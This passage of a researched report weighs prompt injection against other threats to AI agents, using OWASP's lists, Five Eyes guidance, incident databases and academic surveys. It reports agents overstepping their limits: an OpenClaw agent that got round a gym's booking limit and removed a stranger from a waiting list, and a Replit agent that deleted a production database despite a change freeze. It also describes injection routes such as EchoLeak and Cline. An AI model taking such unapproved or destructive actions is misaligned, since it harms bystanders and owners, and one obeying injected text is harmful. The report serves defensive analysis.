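Finally, attackers may make few attempts, and practitioners may overrate the threat. Voters may think of prompt injection first because it is the oldest and best-known attack specific to LLMs, it came first in every edition of the list, and most academic research on agent security concerns attacks through the model's input. Many of the people who discuss the list also sell protection. Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, and the project's sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI. But commercial interest can't fully explain the vote, since the same companies could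 sell protection against excessive agency or supply-chain attacks.

Voters could also be right to rank a rare attack first. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects harm that has already occurred. A prompt injection that could expose every file an employee can read may deserve attention before anyone has used it that way. Ranking it first would then be a judgement about possible damage, which the number of past cases can't confirm or refute.

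Citadelo makes the strongest opposing claim, that exploitation of prompt injection in real products is "getting increasingly rare". OWASP's low incident count does not show such a decline, because OWASP first used incident data in 2026 and has no earlier count to compare it with.

### What evidence would decide between the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check, mostly with data that companies already hold.

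| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many real attempts, with more successes at companies that have weaker defences | Attempts and outcomes at comparable companies |
| Missing public records | Many more confirmed cases in private reports than in public databases | Bounty reports, including declined ones |
| Labelling by consequence | The share of prompt injection rises when each record can have several labels | OWASP's records, relabelled by people |
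| Undetected attacks | Old logs contain successful attacks that nobody reported | Stored prompts, tool calls and network records |
| Overrated threat | Few serious attempts even on poorly defended agents, and small losses | Monitored decoy agents and insurance claims |

The easiest test would be to relabel a sample of OWASP's records. Two people could read a few hundred, chosen at random, and note separately how the attacker got in and what happened afterwards. If 15 per cent of them involved prompt injection, OWASP would not need a defence effect to explain why prompt injection seemed to be missing. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the public index that allows several labels for each case, would be a convenient starting point because it also has a column for CVE numbers, which a researcher could use to compare how often prompt injections and other attacks lack one.

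Decoy agents could test whether the incident count is low because attackers make few attempts. A researcher could connect an agent to a mailbox of fake but attractive documents and record every hostile message it receives. The documents could contain a web address that nobody has a legitimate reason to visit, so a visit would suggest that an attack had succeeded. If such agents ran for a year without a serious attempt, it would be hard to argue that defences explained the low count.

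New reporting rules will help less. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, but *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes this duty as aimed at other problems. An agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it may have no flaw for the manufacturer to report.

### Attempts, successes and losses in 2026

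Reports of real attacks are easy to misread because they may count attempts, successes or losses. An attempt is hostile text placed where an agent may read it. It succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, and it causes a loss if somebody is worse off as a result. In Gray Swan's first public contest, for example, roughly 8,700 attempts succeeded without causing any losses.

The attack on Cline is one of the few cases from 2026 with evidence at every step, from the malicious issue to the unauthorised release. The prompt injection was serious in that it succeeded, but its known losses were minor, since the release only added a legitimate program.

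Most other prompt injections that made news in 2026 were researchers' demonstrations. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy* summarises OWASP's round-up for January to early April, which includes GrafanaGhost, a way to extract data through an indirect injection aimed at the AI features of the monitoring software Grafana. The summary describes no actual theft. The ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in December, also had no known victims.

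The same round-up includes other kinds of attacks that had gone further. Attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, to run commands through its MCP server settings. A supply-chain breach involving the company Mercor and the software package LiteLLM affected AI research labs. These cases suggest that criminals can often attack AI systems without persuading a model. They don't show how often criminals choose each method, because OWASP selected notable cases rather than a random sample.

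Detection counts from security products need even more care. Suppose a filter scans 10 million emails, of which 100 contain a real injection. If it catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one ordinary email in a thousand, it will report about 10,090 detections, and fewer than 1 per cent will be real. Some of those 90 may be tests by the customer's own staff. A company that sells the filter has a reason to publish the larger number. To support a claim about losses, the company would also have to show that the agents would have obeyed the injected text and what they could have accessed.

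### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to it, according to AI Era's *OWASP*. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes this as the difference between the model layer and the execution layer.

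The two lists overlap a good deal in practice. An email assistant that forwards sales figures to a stranger involves prompt injection and excessive agency from the first list and at least two categories from the second. Mend.io therefore recommends identifying what each AI component can do, such as call tools, remember earlier sessions or change data, before deciding which list to consult.

The first agentic category is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve or how it chooses its next steps. Prompt injection is a main method, and the attacker's text may arrive in a document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. The other nine can begin with prompt injection too:

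| Number | Category | Meaning | How prompt injection could start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or decisions | An email gives the agent a new task |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | A web page makes it send a private file |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits an agent's credentials or the authority a user has delegated to it | A support ticket makes it use its owner's database access |
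| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other component the agent relies on is malicious or altered | An issue title leads to a poisoned software release |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that its developer or user did not intend | A city name passed to a search tool runs as Python |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker corrupts information the agent stores or retrieves for later use | An email plants a false preference in its memory |
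| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without properly checking who sent them or whether someone changed them | A deceived agent passes the attacker's instructions to others |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents and systems | A false approval sets off a series of payments |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on an agent's apparent expertise and approves or reveals something harmful | A deceived assistant presents a dangerous change as routine |
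| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | Planted instructions keep steering it after the original task |

None of these nine requires prompt injection. A stranger who gives OpenClaw orders under someone else's display name commits identity abuse. The attacker in the Amazon Q case used a stolen token to alter a component. A poisoned model can become a rogue agent without reading any hostile text. Cascading failures can start with a mistake, such as a wrong price that one agent calculates and several others use.

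Goal hijack can also happen without prompt injection. Someone who steals an OpenClaw owner's token can give the agent a new goal through the normal controls, and the agent would be right to treat the order as authorised. Conversely, an injection can do harm without replacing the agent's goal. During EchoLeak, Copilot could still answer the employee's question while adding stolen data to an image URL.

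Identity abuse and memory poisoning deserve separate categories because they change what a defender has to do after an attack. NTTデータ先端技術 quotes a passage OWASP added to its prompt injection entry, about text planted in trusted places such as bug trackers and feedback forms. The person who writes a support ticket may have no access to the company's database, but the agent that reads the ticket may have its user's full access. The company has to reduce what the agent can do while it handles tickets, because deleting one ticket does not stop the next from doing the same.

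Deleting the original message does not undo memory poisoning, because the agent has already saved the false information and may have copied it into other notes. The owner has to find everything the agent stored after reading the message, which is much easier if the agent records the source of each memory. Ordinary disclosure leaves no false memories to clean up, although the owner cannot take back the stolen data.

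The order of the agentic list is weak evidence about which risks are greatest. Wilson said in 2026 that OWASP had only then collected enough incident data to influence an LLM list, and the agentic list came out eight months earlier. Its order therefore seems to rest on expert judgement, so the numbers ASI01 to ASI10 are safer to use as labels than as measured ranks. Goal hijack is a sensible place to start reading, since it can lead to most of the other categories. But its position does not independently confirm prompt injection's first place in the LLM list, because the same OWASP project produced both lists and many of the same concerns shaped them.

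OWASP also has a severity score for AI systems, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, from 19 March 2026, extends version 4.0 of CVSS, according to AI Era. A severity score is narrower in scope than either list. One prompt injection can score higher than another because the agent it affects has more authority, but ranking prompt injection as a whole would also require knowing how many such agents exist and how often they are attacked.

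## Where government guidance and academic surveys place it

OWASP numbers its risks from one to ten, while the government agencies and academics who write about agents mostly sort threats into groups. When academics count something, they usually count papers or incidents. They have studied prompt injection more than most other threats to agents, but much of the harm in the two largest incident studies of 2026 involved no attacker.

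### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes five groups of risk and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario | Prompt injection |
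|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker approves payments through a procurement agent | Not named |
| Design and configuration | Components are insecure, or the system checks permissions only once | A compromised scheduling component opens customer accounts | Not named |
| Behaviour | An agent takes a harmful shortcut, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs | Named, with jailbreaks and data poisoning |
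| Structural | Errors or attacks spread between connected agents and tools | A malicious tool sends harmful instructions to an agent, which spreads them | Described without the name |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't explain the error | Not named |

The agencies first mention prompt injection before these groups, in a passage on the risks that agents inherit from LLMs. Their example is a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They add in the next passage that a web search can bring an indirect injection into the agent's context. In their later advice on controls, they recommend filters and a clear instruction hierarchy, but say input controls are only a partial mitigation.

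The agencies do not rank the five groups or the attacks within them. They call privilege risks "a key concern" but do not compare them with the others. They describe threat intelligence on agents as still evolving, so they had little data to base a ranking on. They say OWASP's 2025 LLM list and MITRE ATLAS focus on weaknesses in LLMs and may miss attacks specific to agents.

Prompt injection is only partly inherited from the underlying model. Shahriar and colleagues sorted published attacks by whether the same weakness exists in a model without tools. They classed 20 of 25 jailbreak entries as inherited from the model or made worse by the agent, but 23 of 36 injection entries as specific to agents, because a model on its own never reads a tool's output. An agent inherits the model's inability to separate instructions from content, but its exposure to strangers' text comes from connecting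 the model to email or the web, so a company can reduce that exposure without waiting for a better model.

### The procurement agent

In the privilege scenario, an organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because these actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent.

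The agencies call this a confused deputy. They don't specify how the attacker compromised the tool or what form the requests took, so the scenario could happen in at least two ways. The tool might return text containing an instruction to approve an invoice, which would be prompt injection. Or the tool's code might contact the payment system directly, using a credential the agent had shared with it. In that case the model would never receive a hostile instruction, and training it to resist injections would not help.

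Some of the agencies' recommendations work against both routes. If the agent can draft payments but not approve them, an attacker can't use either the injected text or the shared credential to approve one. Human approval also helps if the payment system enforces it. The agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Other controls cover only one route. Filters may catch the hostile text but don't prevent misuse of the credential. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one works, but a deceived agent would request a new one.

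The organisation in the scenario also broke the agencies' most general rule, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Following it would have prevented the loss, but would also have ruled out this job and many others that companies want agents to do.

### A gym booking with no attacker

In August 2026 an Australian man, whom the press called Andrew, described how his OpenClaw agent had harmed a stranger after he asked it to book his morning gym classes. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

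Andrew then asked the agent whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel someone else's place, so the agent removed the person at the top of the list, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it couldn't.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. But many readers doubted Andrew's account because he works for a company that sells AI products.

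The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 11 August, attributing the facts to ABC News. It treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The May guidance groups specification gaming with prompt injection under behaviour, but the two have different causes. Nobody had planted text for Andrew's agent to read, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect. A model that never followed outside instructions could have done the same thing.

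It is less clear how far the agent misunderstood Andrew. Moving one person up a waiting list always moves someone else down, so his request was bound to disadvantage another customer, but he had not approved removing that customer from the list.

In a different scenario from the guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to change files across the system.

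| Case | Who wanted the harm? | How did the request arrive? | What would have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider | In an email the agent read | Limits on where data can go |
| Firewall logs | A user without the right to ask | As an ordinary request | A check on the requester's rights |
| Gym booking | Nobody | The user asked for something else | A check in the gym's software, or the user's approval of each change |

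The gym's missing check is an ordinary software flaw. Fixing it would stop Andrew's agent, a human intruder and a hijacked agent. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, called the incident a "textbook alignment failure" but told Information Age that the real risk was the fragile infrastructure agents can exploit. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, said the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject this kind of behaviour.

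### How much of the recorded harm had an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. They included an incident only if an LLM agent had acted through a tool and either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They compared each report with its most detailed source and corrected 76 reports. In one case, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

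Of the 199 incidents that met all the criteria, 72 involved real-world harm, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Prompt injection accounted for only 2 of the 72, compared with 76 of 89 demonstrated attacks. Untrusted instructions were the most common root cause across all 199 incidents, with 82 cases (41 per cent), so prompt injection would rank first among all incidents but not among those that caused real-world harm.

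*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts 487 events from 2022 to 2026. The 184 that caused real harm consist of 92 attacks in the wild, 87 failures with no adversary, and 5 cases from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures. Failures with no adversary make up 47 per cent of the harmful cases, compared with 86 per cent in the other study.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. The registry also includes attacks on AI systems that took no action themselves, and harm that occurred when people acted on a model's output. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to cause harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading theirs that way, because they don't know how many agents are in use.

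Both counts also depend on who publishes. A single security blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 registry entries in which a generative AI system acted. Excluding those entries raises the share with real harm from 24 to 31 per cent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents, so researchers rely on what victims, companies and journalists choose to disclose. A deleted database is easier to notice than a theft like ShadowLeak, so the true number of harmful prompt injections could be well above two.

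### Testing whether the reported cause was the real one

Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline to test their reported causes. In one incident, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database after its user had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

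The team built a project whose automated tests ran on the live database, and a control version whose tests ran on a temporary one. They gave current models a bug to fix in each version and calculated

effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

The models erased the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. No hostile text was involved. The models ran the tests, as a programmer fixing a bug normally would, and the tests erased the data.

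Across all the replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. Steinberger may therefore be right that models usually avoid such behaviour. But the remaining failures are too frequent for an agent with access to live systems. (They would be rarer in everyday use, because the team built these sessions around a known hazard.)

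Each of the five models did more harm in the replications that had no attacker than in those based on prompt injections. This is weaker evidence than it seems that prompt injection is the lesser danger, because each replication followed the original report and so tested newer models against attacks designed for older systems. A real attacker would revise the injected text until it worked, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke twelve defences.

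Protections that search for injected instructions can't prevent an accident that involves none. The team instead added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. This reduced harm to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83 to 98 per cent across the models. However, somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning. Two more general defences, asking the user to confirm actions and tracking where data came from, prevented all harm in the tests and can also help against prompt injection.

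### What academic surveys count

Academic surveys mostly measure what researchers have written about. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) call prompt injection the "most widely discussed" attack in the literature. They also claim that "the primary security threat to any agent is the prompt itself", because prompts tell an agent how to behave. That reason explains why prompt injection is possible but does not compare its harm with that of other attacks. In one experiment they cite, 94.4 per cent of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all of them were vulnerable to attacks that exploited their trust in other agents, which would support a different ranking.

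Researchers may choose prompt injection partly because it is easy to study. Shahriar and colleagues identified how the attack reached the agent in 74 papers. In 56.8 per cent of these papers, it came through the user's message or the system prompt. Testing such an attack requires no tools, long-term memory or second agent. Only five papers studied attacks through messages between agents, and none studied attacks on an agent's review of its own work. A company can infer little from these counts about whether its own agents are safe from those attacks.

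Hossain and colleagues come closest to ranking the threats by danger. They found 36 papers on prompt injection, three on code injection and two on sandbox escapes. They rated prompt injection high in severity but the other two critical, the top level, which they reserve for attacks that take over a system or make irreversible changes. They based the ratings on the worst cases in the literature, and they state that the number of papers on an attack does not show how dangerous it is.

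These ratings depend on which consequences of an attack the assessor counts. Prompt injection can lead to one of the attacks rated critical, as the Cline case showed, so an assessor who counts that later attack could reasonably rate the injection critical too. The same injection might deserve a much lower rating in an agent that can only draft text.

The choice of categories can also make prompt injection look smaller. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) sorts threats by where the attacker gets in. It puts direct injection under "prompt abuse", together with jailbreaks, and indirect injection under "environment injection", so a count by category would split prompt injection between two of the six groups. Chhabra and colleagues' categories can make it look larger, because their first group combines prompt injection with jailbreaks. They also include accidental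 cases, such as a badly worded user request that overrides the system's instructions.

| Survey | What it reviewed | Categories | Place of prompt injection | Basis of any ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues, October 2025 | Research on attacks, defences and benchmarks | Five groups of threat | In the first group, with jailbreaks | Research attention |
| Shahriar and colleagues, October 2025, later revised | 274 papers, 86 of them on threats | Seven classes of attack | One of the two most studied, with jailbreaks | Research attention |
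| Wang, Li and colleagues, papers up to October 2025 | 78 papers | Ways to write an injection and places to stop it | The only threat covered | None |
| Deng and colleagues, March 2026 | Research on attacks and defences | Six families, by point of entry | Split between two families | None |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 | 13 types in four layers | Most studied, but below the top level of severity | Research attention and, separately, severity |

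Surveys can also disagree about the purpose of attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues assigned one main attack goal to each of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. In 30 papers the goal was to change what the system did, and in only four it was to steal data. Shahriar and colleagues allowed several goals per paper and found data theft in 46.8 per cent of the 79 threat papers that stated a goal. Their sample also covers other kinds of attack, but the difference in labelling rules probably explains part of the gap. For example, an email that makes an assistant forward a file both changes the assistant's behaviour and steals data.

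*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey, criticises this reliance on one dimension at a time, such as the component under attack or the attacker's method. Using only one dimension can hide the path an attack takes through an agent, such as EchoLeak's route from an email to an image address.

NIST's frameworks don't establish how the threats rank either. Kumar and colleagues note that the frameworks organise risks, controls and attack techniques rather than actual events, so they cannot show how often each threat causes harm. Chhabra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NIST's guidance on generative AI was still being adapted to autonomous agents.

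### What experts were asked

Expert surveys could compare threats that researchers have studied to different extents, but the available ones cover other questions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports an exercise in which experts identified coming challenges, barriers to solving them and research directions, but ranking threats was not among its stated aims.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks 24 broad areas of AI risk, based on a survey of 272 experts in several countries. Each expert chose the three areas that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. The most frequently chosen area was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent). If everyone had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5 per cent, so the top area had only about twice the support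 expected by chance.

The experts did not compare prompt injection with stolen credentials or ordinary software flaws, so their answers can't show whether it is a greater threat to agents. The survey's rankings also varied with the question asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when all the experts named their top concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Ranking threats to agents by how much they worry people could give results just as different from ranking them by the damage they do.
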